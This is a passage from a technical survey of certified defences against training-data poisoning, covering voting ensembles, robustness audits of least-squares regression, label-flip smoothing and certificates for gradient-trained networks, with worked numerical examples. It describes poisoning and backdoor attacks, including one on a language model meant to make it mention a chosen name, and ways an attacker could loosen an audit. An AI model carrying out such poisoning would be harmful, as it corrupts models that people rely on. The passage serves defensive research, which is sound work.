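In the earlier example, nine clean rows are at x = 1, y = 1 and one poisoned row is at x = 10, y = −10. If the rule puts two rows in each of five parts, four submodels have a slope of 1, and the one whose part contains the poisoned row has a slope of −0.98. At x = 2, the four predict 2 and the fifth predicts −1.96. For limits of 1 and 3, all five predictions are below the upper limit and four are above the lower one, so R is the smaller of 5 − 3 and 4 − 3, which is 1. Removing the poisoned row is one change, so the same ensemble trained on the clean data must also predict a value between 1 and 3, and it does predict 2.

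A large R does not show that the data are clean. An attacker who gained control of 90 of 101 submodels by inserting 90 rows could make the ensemble predict almost anything, and R would be 39 for limits around that false value. The theorem still holds, because the clean data are 90 changes away and R covers only 39. The defender has to use other evidence, such as who could submit data, to judge how many rows an attacker might have changed.

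Working backwards from the received data also makes the weighted certificates more useful. Hammoudeh and Lowd defend their restriction to deletions by pointing out that some attackers can insert rows but not delete them. If the attacker only inserted rows, deleting those rows from the received data recovers the clean data, and a certificate against deletions covers this kind of change. The certificate would not protect the model against rows that the attacker inserts later.

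### Later voting schemes

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) calls voting the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. Researchers have improved the voting schemes for classifiers, but not every improvement helps with regression.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote between the two leading labels. Suppose four submodels vote for "cat", three for "dog" and two for "horse". In the second round, the two that voted for "horse" choose between "cat" and "dog", and if both prefer "cat", its lead grows from one vote to three. On three image data sets, this raised certified accuracy by up to three to four percentage points over earlier methods. A second vote cannot help regression, because a limit has only two sides and every submodel has already voted for one of them.

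Other changes should carry over more easily. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging, which trains the submodels on random subsets of the rows and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability, and hash bagging, which aims to protect many predictions at once. A pointwise certificate is computed as if the attacker targeted that prediction alone, but one set of changes to the training data may not be able to do the worst possible damage to every prediction. Since a limit turns each regression prediction into a vote, the defender could in principle use both methods with a median.

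*Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) splits the features, rather than the rows, among the submodels. This protects a classifier against an attacker who controls a few unknown features, even if the attacker alters them in every row. Taking the median of the submodels' predictions would give the same protection for regression. However, all the submodels share the responses, so altering one response could affect them all.

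Voting schemes may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n rows to get a particular prediction right, no method can withstand more than N/n poisoned rows out of N, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data into parts of about n rows, training a submodel on each and taking a vote is close to the best possible, as long as the submodels learn efficiently.

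The conjecture concerns classification, but the example with 100 informative rows follows the same pattern. Splitting the 10,000 rows into about 60 parts gives the highest R for the right prediction, roughly 18. An attacker who deletes all 100 informative rows defeats every method, so no method could certify the right prediction with an R more than about five times as large.

Real attacks may also do less damage than the certificates allow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to language models and tests it against an attack meant to make the model mention a chosen name or topic. The attacker altered 10% of the training examples, far more than a certificate for 20 submodels could cover. In the worst case tested, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against a single model and 2% of the time against an ensemble of 20.

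## Can ordinary least squares be certified on the data set in hand?

Many analysts prefer a single least-squares fit on all the rows to a median ensemble because they want to interpret the coefficients. This fit has no protection against future insertions, but a defender who already has the poisoned data can still calculate how far the fit could be from the one the clean data would have given.

If the attacker inserted at most m rows and changed nothing else, deleting those rows recovers the clean data. The defender doesn't know which rows they are, but the fit to the clean data is one of the fits produced by deleting at most m rows. Any range that contains all of these fits therefore contains the clean fit. The argument assumes nothing about where the clean data came from, so the true relationship does not have to be linear.

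It also means that if an attack is within the budget, the range must include the coefficient that the clean data would give. If ten inserted rows moved a coefficient from 2 to −1, deleting them moves it back to 2, so the range for m = 10 must include 2. A wide range does not prove that there was an attack, because clean data can also give one if a few rows determine the result.

The argument fails if the attacker also deleted or replaced clean rows, because the clean data then contain rows the defender has never seen, and these could have any leverage.

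### Deleting one row

A defender can find the effect of deleting a single row without refitting the model. Let β be the coefficients fitted to all the rows and β₋ᵢ the coefficients without row i. Then

β − β₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where rᵢ is the row's residual in the full fit and hᵢ is its leverage. XᵀX is the matrix of summed products between features, which for a single feature is just the sum of x².

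In the earlier ten-row example, the sum of x² is 109 and the slope is −0.83. The poisoned row, at x = 10, has a residual of −1.65 and a leverage of 0.917. By the formula, its effect on the slope is 10 × (−1.65) / (109 × 0.083), or about −1.83, so the slope without this row is −0.83 + 1.83 = 1. Deleting a clean row gives a slope of −0.85. If the attacker inserted at most one row, the clean slope lies between −0.85 and 1. This range contains the correct slope but is too wide to determine its sign.

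Deleting several rows together can change the slope by much more than the sum of their individual effects. If the attacker inserts two copies of the poisoned row, the slope is −0.91. Deleting either copy raises it by only 0.08, because the other copy still keeps the slope low, but deleting both raises it by 1.91.

The defender therefore has to consider sets of rows, and there are too many to try. A data set of 1,000 rows has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten rows.

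### A fast search that proves no safety

Economists took up this problem to find out whether a published conclusion depends on a handful of observations. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) showed that dropping less than 1% of the sample can reverse some results from high-profile studies, even when the standard errors are small.

One method calculates each row's influence, the rate at which the coefficient changes as the row's weight falls slightly below 1. For least squares, this is the leave-one-out formula without the division by 1 − h, where h is the row's leverage. The method then adds the largest influences to predict the effect of deleting those rows together. Because the prediction comes from a Taylor expansion, it is most accurate for small subsets, as *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*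 (2023) notes in an application to gene data.

High leverage can make the influence-based prediction badly wrong. If the data contain two copies of the poisoned row, the slope is predicted to rise from −0.91 to −0.83 when both are deleted, but it actually rises to 1. An analyst who relied on the prediction alone would wrongly conclude that the slope would stay negative.

Refitting the model without the chosen rows corrects this error and takes only one more regression. The refit proves that deleting this many rows can do at least this much damage, but a certificate requires proof that no other set of the same size could do more.

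Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma refined the search by recalculating all the influences after each deletion. The refined search can still miss a group of rows that matter only jointly. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, built an example in which only a small group of rows carries any information about the coefficient. The fit passes almost exactly through these rows, so their residuals and influences are close to zero and the search does not select them. Deleting the whole group would leave the coefficient undetermined. When the group was small, the search deleted about 30 times as many rows as necessary.

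Some researchers have nevertheless used the search as proof of safety. A study of incarceration in the American South reported that reversing its result would require deleting at least 19% of the data, but *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) found that deleting 28 of the 504 rows, less than 6%, was enough. A study of national growth statistics put the minimum at about 5%, but deleting 110 of 3,895 rows, or 2.8%, was enough.

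### Proofs for a few features

To certify a sign, the defender needs a lower bound on how many rows someone must delete to reverse it. If the bound is 23, no set of 22 inserted rows can be responsible for the sign.

Moitra and Rohatgi gave algorithms that compute such bounds when there are few features. The algorithms allow fractional deletions, which reduce a row's weight to anything between 0 and 1. Deleting whole rows is a special case, so a lower bound for fractional deletions also holds for deleting whole rows.

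Suppose a regression has two features, and we want to know how much row weight someone must remove to bring the first coefficient to zero. If we knew the second coefficient, we would also know every residual, and the conditions for a least-squares fit would be linear in the row weights. A linear program could then find the smallest deletion. Since the second coefficient can change as rows are removed, the algorithm divides its possible values into intervals and calculates a lower bound on the deletion for each. The smallest of these bounds holds for every possible value of the second coefficient.

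With d features, the algorithm has to divide a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that no exact algorithm can avoid this kind of growth, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Their own exact algorithm takes time of order n to the power of d³, up to a constant in the exponent, so they tested faster approximate methods. These methods are guaranteed to come close to the true number if the data meet a mild condition, but in the experiments they used modified versions whose upper and lower bounds are valid for any data.

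The methods were tested on the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 census tracts. In one regression, house values rose with the share of land zoned for large lots, after controlling for the number of rooms and access to highways. Deleting 38 to 40 tracts would remove this effect. The certificate gave a lower bound of 22.4, so at least 23 whole tracts would have to be deleted.

With the crime rate as the only control, the greedy search deleted 90% of the tracts before the effect vanished, although deleting 27% was enough. The certified minimum was 8%. The tracts in the 27% all had low crime rates and some land zoned for large lots, while the other 73% had no such land. The greedy search therefore overlooked a distinct group of rows in a real dataset.

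In regressions on all 156 ordered pairs of features, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other for 116 pairs. Some conclusions depended on fewer than ten rows, while others held even with more than half the data removed.

### Exact answers for simple experiments

Freund and Hopkins found an exact and very fast method for regressions with an intercept and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a household was offered a loan. The slope is the treated group's average response minus the untreated group's. If the slope is positive, the deletions that lower it most are the highest responses in the treated group and the lowest in the untreated group. The algorithm therefore only has to try each way of dividing the deletions between the two groups.

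Suppose the treated responses are 3, 5 and 10, with a mean of 6, and the untreated responses are 1, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3.3. Deleting the 10 lowers the treated mean to 4, which is still above 3.3. Deleting the 1 raises the untreated mean to 4.5, which is still below 6. No single deletion can therefore reverse the sign of the difference. Deleting both rows reverses it, since 4 is less than 4.5.

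Freund and Hopkins applied the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, with 961 to 16,560 rows each. The smallest deletions that reverse the sign are:

- 15 rows in Mongolia
- 13 in Bosnia
- 11 in Morocco
- 9 in the Philippines
- 6 in India
- 1 in Ethiopia
- 1 in Mexico

The Mexican trial was the largest of the seven, yet the sign of its estimated effect depends on a single row. The size of a data set is therefore a poor guide to how many inserted rows it can withstand.

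A similar method works for studies that compare changes over time in two groups. In a well-known minimum-wage study with 384 pairs of before-and-after observations, reversing the result requires removing ten pairs. For general regressions, Freund and Hopkins used an integer-programming solver. It found nearly matching upper and lower bounds for more than 90% of the Boston pairs, but no useful lower bound for the incarceration or growth data.

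### Moments measured instead of assumed

Freund and Hopkins also turned an argument from robust statistics into a certificate. They use the received rows to calculate a limit on the fourth-moment ratio of the clean features, whereas Klivans and colleagues assume a limit K.

The limit matters because deleted rows can carry only a limited share of the features' variation. With a single feature scaled so that the average of x² is 1, deleting a share ε of the rows moves the slope by at most

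√(Cε) / (1 − √(Kε)),

where C is the average of x²r² over all the received rows and r is the residual. If the slope is 1, C is 1 and K is 3, as for a Gaussian feature with independent noise of the same variance, this certifies the sign against the deletion of up to 13% of the rows. If K is 20, the figure is 3.3%.

An insertion attack leaves every clean row in the received data, so this avoids having to check a moment condition on clean rows that may be missing. An attacker can still insert rows with extreme values, which increases K and weakens the certificate, but the certificate remains true.

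With several features, K is hard to compute exactly, so the algorithm bounds it from above using the largest singular value of a matrix. On 1,000 simulated rows with four Gaussian features, it certified that reversing a sign takes at least 102 deletions. The smallest known set of deletions that reverses the sign has 409 rows. The algorithm did not improve on the other methods on any of the real data sets.

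### Certificates for hundreds of features

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, produced the first useful lower bounds for real regressions with many features. Their first algorithm, ACRE, starts from a version of the leave-one-out formula for any set of deleted rows:

change in coefficients = (XᵀX over the remaining rows)⁻¹ × (sum of r·x over the deleted rows).

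The residuals r come from the original fit, so the sum is easy to handle. The difficulty is the inverse matrix, because it depends on which rows remain. ACRE therefore splits the change into two parts:

1. The first part is the change that would occur if the matrix stayed as it was before the deletion. This is the sum of the influences, and sorting the rows gives its exact maximum.
2. The second part is the correction for the change in the matrix. ACRE does not calculate this exactly, but finds a limit that holds for every set of k deleted rows.

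The limit on the correction is a product of three quantities, and ACRE bounds each by bounding how long the sum of any k of n given vectors can be. The squared length of a sum is the total of the inner products between all pairs of its vectors. For each vector, the algorithm adds up its k largest inner products, and then it adds up the k largest of these totals. The result is never too low, but it may be too high because the largest inner products for different vectors can involve different sets of partners. The running time grows roughly as n²d, where d is the number of features, so it does not grow exponentially with the number of features or deletions.

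The same calculation works for a prediction if the defender replaces the coefficient of interest with a new feature vector. It then gives a range for the clean model's prediction, and this range is a pointwise certificate for ordinary least squares.

### Categorical columns

ACRE does badly on data with categories, such as countries or regions. Analysts usually give each category its own column, with 1 for rows in that category and 0 for all others. Deleting every row in a small category leaves its column full of zeros, so the matrix that least squares inverts no longer has an inverse, and ACRE's bound becomes infinite.

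The problem of rare features recurs here, but it may not affect the coefficient of interest. If a country has only one row, its own column can fit that row perfectly. Deleting the row makes the country's coefficient impossible to estimate but leaves all the others unchanged.

The second algorithm, OHARE, uses this fact. It subtracts each category's average from the features and responses of the rows in that category, then runs the regression without the category columns. This gives exactly the same coefficients for the other features. Deleting a row now removes that row and also shifts its category's averages for the rows that remain. OHARE bounds both effects within each category. It then uses dynamic programming, working through one category at a time, to find the most damaging way to divide k deletions among the categories.

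The exact zeros in a category column are important. Suppose the column contains 1 in 1% of the rows, and in the other rows it contains one millionth of the response instead of zero. This difference hardly matters until the 1% is deleted. Then the column multiplied by one million equals every remaining response, and the coefficients of all the other features fall to zero. Rubinstein and Hopkins used a similar construction to show that two nearly identical data sets can differ enormously in robustness, so an algorithm whose output changes smoothly with the data cannot distinguish them.

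The tests of OHARE cover 14 regressions from three published studies. The first study compares reported economic growth with nighttime light measured by satellite. The second concerns cash payments to poor households in Mexican villages, and the third concerns a lottery for health insurance in Oregon.

| Study | Rows | Features | Deletions needed to reverse the sign, at least | Smallest damaging set found |
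|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night lights and growth | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |
| Cash payments, ineligible households (three regressions) | 3,769–4,543 | 18 | 5, 17 and 20 | 5, 21 and 26 |
| Cash payments, eligible households (three regressions) | 9,489–10,781 | 18 | 119, 126 and 178 | 224, 314 and 555 |
| Oregon health insurance (seven regressions) | 21,384–23,407 | 18 | 21–77 | 72–257 |

In the night-lights data, Montenegro has only eight rows, so ACRE could certify at most seven deletions. OHARE certified that reversing the study's main result requires deleting at least 29 rows, so an attacker who inserted up to 28 rows, about 0.7% of the data, could not have caused that result. OHARE took 25 seconds on this data. The Oregon regressions took seven to nine minutes each and used up to about 50 gigabytes of memory, because the algorithm stores several tables with a cell for every pair of rows.

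For one of the cash-payment regressions, the two bounds are both five rows. For the night-lights and Oregon data, the smallest damaging set found is three to four times the certified minimum, so the true minimum could be anywhere in that range.

The results for eligible households also depended on a change to the data. Fewer than 0.5% of the households accounted for more than 80% of the variance in land ownership, which made the bounds very loose. Rubinstein and Hopkins replaced land ownership with its logarithm, after adding a constant because many households owned no land, so the certificates apply to the modified regression. The loose bounds on the original data suggest that someone could attack the audit by inserting a few rows with extreme values that fit the existing line. These rows would leave the coefficients almost unchanged but make the certificate too weak to use.

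Rubinstein and Hopkins use distributional assumptions to prove that their bounds are nearly tight. For ACRE, the theorem assumes features with sufficiently light tails and a response that is linear in the features plus Gaussian noise, and it limits the number of deletions to roughly the smaller of n/√d and n²/d². If these assumptions are false, the bounds are still valid but may be far apart.

### Altered responses

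When the attacker can change only responses, certifying least squares is much easier. The prediction for a new feature vector x is a weighted sum of the training responses:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The weights z depend only on the features, so the attacker cannot alter them. Changing the response yᵢ by δ changes the prediction by zᵢδ, whatever happens to the other responses. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses this to find the worst attack exactly. For each row, it multiplies the weight by the largest change allowed in the harmful direction. It then adds up the k largest products.

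With nine rows at x = 1, y = 1, the prediction at x = 2 is 2, and each response has a weight of 2/9. If each altered response can change by at most 1, four alterations move the prediction by at most 0.89 and five by at most 1.11. A prediction that must stay between 1 and 3 is therefore certified against four alterations, but five can push it outside that range.

The defender has to limit how much each response can change, because otherwise an attacker could move the prediction as far as they liked by changing a single response with a non-zero weight. The limits can differ from row to row. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts salaries from its current pay and suspects that it underpays each woman by up to $2,000. The defender would allow women's salaries to rise by up to that amount and keep men's salaries fixed. In another of their examples, changing one salary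 by $10,000 raises a new employee's predicted salary from $85,720 to $90,956.

The exact method repeats the calculation for every new feature vector. A faster version calculates the range that each coefficient can reach once, then combines these ranges for each new prediction. The combined range is usually too wide, because the attack that maximises one coefficient may not maximise another. If the combined range stays within the limits, the prediction is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

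Both versions leave the training procedure unchanged and assume nothing about the distribution of the data, but they require correct features and no missing or inserted rows.

### Random labels

Least squares can also serve as a classifier, by fitting the labels 0 and 1 and predicting whichever is closer to the fitted value. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) certify linear classifiers against altered training labels. In principle, the defender randomly flips each training label with some probability q, trains a classifier, repeats this many times, and predicts the label that the classifiers output most often.

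For example, suppose each label is flipped with probability q = 40%. If the attacker changes one label, the probability of any particular set of randomised labels changes by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If only 5% of the randomised classifiers disagree with the majority, then after five altered labels at most 5% × 1.5⁵, or 38%, can disagree, so the prediction cannot change. With six altered labels the limit is 57%, which is more than half, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

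Randomised smoothing usually estimates such percentages from a sample of random trials, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a formula to bound them, which makes the certificate deterministic and adds little computing time. For least squares, the fitted value is a weighted sum of independently flipped labels, so they don't need to train thousands of models. Their certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, though, not to an ordinary least-squares fit.

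### When exact robustness is hard to compute

Sorting finds the worst altered responses because least squares has a simple formula. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a classification problem in which the attacker knows the model is a linear classifier but not how the victim trains it. It defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits every label and gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants.

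It is NP-complete to decide whether altering fewer than a given number of training labels can change a test point's predicted label. Gupta and colleagues prove this by translating vertex cover into training data. Vertex cover is a well-known hard problem that asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They create one training row for each point and one for each link, arranged so that changing the test point's predicted label requires altering the labels of the rows for a set of points that touches every link. The result does not apply to least-squares regression with altered responses, where sorting solves the problem.

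One method calculates a lower bound on robustness by splitting the training rows into small groups, finding the exact robustness of each group with an integer program, and adding up the results. The sum is valid because any successful set of changes must also succeed within each group. The reported average robustness on 15 public data sets was as low as 3%. In a set of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier classify a particular 0 as a 4.

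However, a lower bound on this number does not always protect a real classifier, because the definition requires a perfect fit to the altered labels. Suppose there are three rows at x = 1 and three at x = 3, and each group has two positive labels and one negative. The attacker wants a negative prediction at x = 2. Changing one positive label in each group, two changes in total, makes the majority negative in both, so the linear classifier with the fewest errors predicts negative everywhere. The definition of Gupta and colleagues gives a robustness of three, because a perfect fit that predicts negative at x = 2 requires all the labels in one group to be negative and all those in the other to match one another.

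## Can certificates cover models trained by gradient descent?

The audits of least squares rely on an exact formula for the fitted coefficients, which neural networks lack. An ensemble can certify any type of model, but it trains each submodel on only part of the data. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify a single model trained on all the rows.

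Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, follows the training step by step and keeps a range for every parameter. Gradient descent starts from some initial parameters. At each step it averages the gradients for a batch of rows and moves the parameters a short distance, set by the learning rate, in the opposite direction. Each parameter's range must contain every value it could have reached under any poisoning of the batches so far that the attacker's budget allows. After the last step, the defender calculates the lowest and highest predictions that parameters within these ranges could give.

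The resulting certificate for that prediction requires no assumption about where the data came from or whether the relationship is linear. The main version instead requires a limit on the size of the changes. The attacker may alter up to n rows, but can move each feature and each response by no more than a set amount.

### One update on a one-parameter model

Suppose ten rows all have x = 1 and y = 1, and the model predicts θx. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and every batch contains all ten rows. The attacker may change one response by up to 0.5.

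With squared error, a row's gradient is 2x(θx − y), which is −2 for each unaltered row. For the altered row it is between −3 and −1, so the average gradient is between −2.1 and −1.9. After one step, θ is between 0.19 and 0.21, compared with 0.2 without an attack.

In the second step, θ can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.21, so an unaltered row's gradient can be anywhere from 2(0.19 − 1) = −1.62 to 2(0.21 − 1) = −1.58. The altered response can move the average by another 0.1 in either direction, so the average is between −1.72 and −1.48. The method finds the new lower end by combining the lowest parameter with the highest gradient, which gives 0.19 + 0.148 = 0.338. The opposite combination gives the new upper end, 0.21 + 0.172 = 0.382. The range has widened from 0.02 to 0.044.

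### Why the ranges widen

Some of this growth is real, because the altered response affects both steps. But the attacker can't reach either end of the new range. The lower end, for example, combines a θ of 0.19 with a gradient of −1.48, which requires θ to be 0.21. The attacker can only reach values from 0.342 to 0.378.

This mismatch matters more with every step. In real training, a parameter that is too high has a higher gradient, so the update lowers it more, and each step shrinks an existing difference by 20%. The range calculation treats the parameter and its gradient as independent, so each step enlarges the difference by 20%.

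| Steps | θ without an attack | Values the attacker can reach | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.342 to 0.378 | 0.338 to 0.382 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.63 to 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 | −0.88 to 2.86 |

Suppose the prediction at x = 2 must stay between 1 and 3. After 10 steps, the calculated range for the prediction is 1.27 to 2.30, so the defender can certify it. After 20 steps, the calculated range is −1.76 to 5.71, so the defender can no longer certify the prediction, even though the attacker could only move it to between 1.88 and 2.08.

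More data helps, because one altered row then has less effect on the average. With 1,000 rows instead of ten, the calculated range for θ after 20 steps is only 0.04 wide. A lower learning rate does not help in this example, because training then needs more steps to get as close to the answer. Sosnin and colleagues likewise found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

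### From one parameter to a network

For a neural network, the method passes ranges forward through the layers to bound each row's prediction, then backward to bound its gradients. Many neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the method has to allow for both cases when the input could have either sign. The ranges tend to widen exponentially with the number of layers.

Having many parameters also makes the certificate looser. For each parameter, the method picks the n rows that would move it most if altered, but a real attacker has to choose one set of n rows for all the parameters.

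In regression, altered features loosen the bounds more than altered responses of the same size, because a feature affects both the prediction and the gradient calculation, while a response affects only the gradient calculation.

### Attackers who can insert anything

Without a limit on the size of the changes, one row can have an arbitrarily large gradient. At θ = 0, the poisoned row from the earlier example (x = 10, y = −10) has a gradient of 200, while each of the nine clean rows has a gradient of −2. The first step would take θ to −1.82.

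To cover such attackers, the defender has to clip the gradients during training, limiting every component of each row's gradient to between −κ and κ. With κ = 2, the poisoned row contributes only 2 and the first step takes θ to 0.16. The guarantee then holds even if the attacker replaces up to n rows with arbitrary data. But clipping reduces the influence of rows with large gradients, so a linear model trained this way is no longer an ordinary least-squares fit.

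Bounding the effect of deletions doesn't require clipping the gradients. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds this effect separately, by dropping the n lowest or the n highest gradients for each parameter. As in the audits of least squares, this bound also covers up to n rows that an attacker has already inserted. In a classification example with 3,000 rows, the bounds for deletion were the tightest of the four kinds of attack compared.

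### What the defender has to fix

Both papers assume that the attacker may know the initial parameters, the order of the rows, and settings such as the learning rate, but cannot influence them. A certificate therefore applies to one training run with one random seed, and a network trained from a different seed needs a new one.

Fixing the order of the rows takes some care when the attacker can insert or delete them. Assigning rows to batches with a hash function, like the one Levine and Feizi use for their ensembles, should keep all the other rows in their original batches.

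The guarantee also covers only n poisoned rows in the whole data set. The calculation allows n in every batch, but an attacker with more than n rows might get them all into the same batch. With batches of 10,000 from two million rows, n = 100 is 1% of each batch but only 0.005% of the data. If the attacker does not know the order and the poisoned rows are spread at random, the guarantee can cover more rows, but it then holds only with high probability.

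### The regression experiments

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on about two million household electricity records, each with 11 features. They trained small networks, most of them with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, in a single pass through the data with batches of 10,000. At each step they calculated upper and lower bounds on the mean squared error for test data.

The bounds widened when the attacker could alter more rows or make larger changes, and when the network was wider or deeper. Larger batches tightened them. A higher learning rate sped up learning but also made the bounds deteriorate faster. The bounds were still informative when the attacker could alter all 10,000 rows in every batch, the whole data set. No recovery guarantee can allow that, and it is possible here only because each change is small.

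The researchers also attacked the model, altering the features of 2,000 rows per batch to push selected parameters as far as possible. The parameters stayed close to their unpoisoned values, moving less than the calculated ranges allowed. The attack was a heuristic, so a stronger one might have moved them further within those ranges.

The second regression test used a much larger network, which predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The researchers first trained it on five videos assumed to be clean. Then they retrained only its last layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting, where an attacker might have altered the recorded angles. Retraining reduced the error on the new video, but the guaranteed error rose with the number of altered angles, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each angle could change.

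The paper says the method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its own timings are more mixed. A training step took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 on the electricity data, 53 seconds instead of 42 on the steering data, and nearly ten times as long as usual on a set of medical images.

The paper does not compare the method with an ensemble on regression. On handwritten digits with altered labels, an ensemble of 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees in every setting, but certifying with it took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for the single model.

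### How much the ranges lose

In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the ranges were on a classification problem small enough to solve exactly, with 128 rows, ten parameters and 14 training steps. The attacker could flip one label. They compared the ranges with exact solutions for one or more steps at a time, adding up the widths for all ten parameters.

| Method | Steps solved together | Total width of the ranges | Time |
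|---|---|---|---|
| Range calculation | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact equations | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact equations | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact equations | 14 (all) | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the width, because the method still keeps only a separate range for each parameter between steps. If two parameters can only be high together or low together, the ranges still allow one to be high while the other is low. The method also allows the attacker to flip a different label at each step. Solving all the steps together removes both problems. Training the model with every possible single flip showed that each end of the exact ranges is reached by some flip.

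### Training as one optimisation problem

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the attack, the whole training run and the final evaluation into one problem. For the one-parameter model, the problem would contain these constraints:

1. Each row has a yes-or-no variable that records whether the attacker alters it. At most n of these variables can be "yes".
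2. An altered response can move by at most 0.5, and the others stay as they are.
3. At each step, a row's gradient equals 2x(θx − y), with the current θ and the possibly altered y.
4. The next θ equals the current one minus 0.1 times the average gradient.

The solver treats the parameter after each gradient descent step as a separate unknown and searches for the attack that makes the final prediction as high or as low as possible. Because the same altered responses appear in every step, the attacker must choose one set of them for the whole training run. For 20 steps of gradient descent, the solver would return the true range of the prediction at x = 2, which is 1.88 to 2.08.

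For a neural network, the problem also needs a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, row and step, to record whether the neuron is active. The constraints multiply weights by neuron outputs, both of which are unknown, and problems with such constraints are NP-hard in general.

The paper describes its method as sound, meaning that every guarantee it gives is true, and complete, meaning that it can prove the safety of any prediction that is safe. The range calculation is sound but incomplete, as its failure after 20 steps shows. Completeness depends on letting the solver finish. As it runs, the solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. The answer is exact once that attack's damage equals the limit. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

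The formulation covers neural networks, but it was tested only at small scale. Every experiment used a single linear layer, with at most 320 training rows and a time limit of one hour. Only one classification task, which used polynomial features, went beyond a linear model. In that task, with 100 rows, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only when five or fewer labels were flipped.

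The regression test used the Diabetes data, which has ten features and a measure of disease progression as the response. The attacker could alter 50 of the 320 training responses by up to 0.5 each and tried to maximize the training loss throughout training. The worst attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

That objective makes the problem hard. With squared error and trusted features, every step of gradient descent is linear in the responses, so the final prediction is a weighted sum of them. The sorting method of Meyer and colleagues would then find the worst effect on any one prediction exactly, without an integer program. The mixed-integer approach is more useful for regression when the attacker can alter features or the model is not linear, but the Diabetes test includes neither case.

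In all these experiments, the earlier range-based methods certified nothing, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small data sets. The range calculation needs many rows to dilute the attack, while the exact method can handle only a few hundred. A table with a few thousand rows, like the house-price data that Hammoudeh and Lowd used, is too large for the exact method and may be too small for the range calculation.

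### Very wide networks

Another approach replaces the network with a simpler model. As a network gets wider, training changes each weight less. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network behaves like a linear model on a fixed set of transformed features. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two rows are in those features.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and others have used this kernel to certify networks against poisoning. According to Sosnin and colleagues, the approach treats the network as a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, and its certificate is deterministic only if the network is infinitely wide. It also covers fewer kinds of attack than Abstract Gradient Training. The approach thus replaces the assumption of a linear model with one of infinite width, but real networks have finite width, so their predictions can differ from those of the kernel model.

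These kernel certificates are for classifiers, including networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Regression should be easier to certify against attacks that change only the training responses. With squared error, the infinitely wide network's prediction is again a weighted sum of those responses, so sorting would find the worst such attack.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* also covers only classification. Its method works with any training algorithm, including gradient descent, but assumes limits on how many rows the attacker alters and by how much, and assumes the attacker cannot insert or delete rows. The defender trains classifiers on random subsets of the rows, with noise added to the features and labels. The certificate applies to the average of these classifiers, not to a single trained network.
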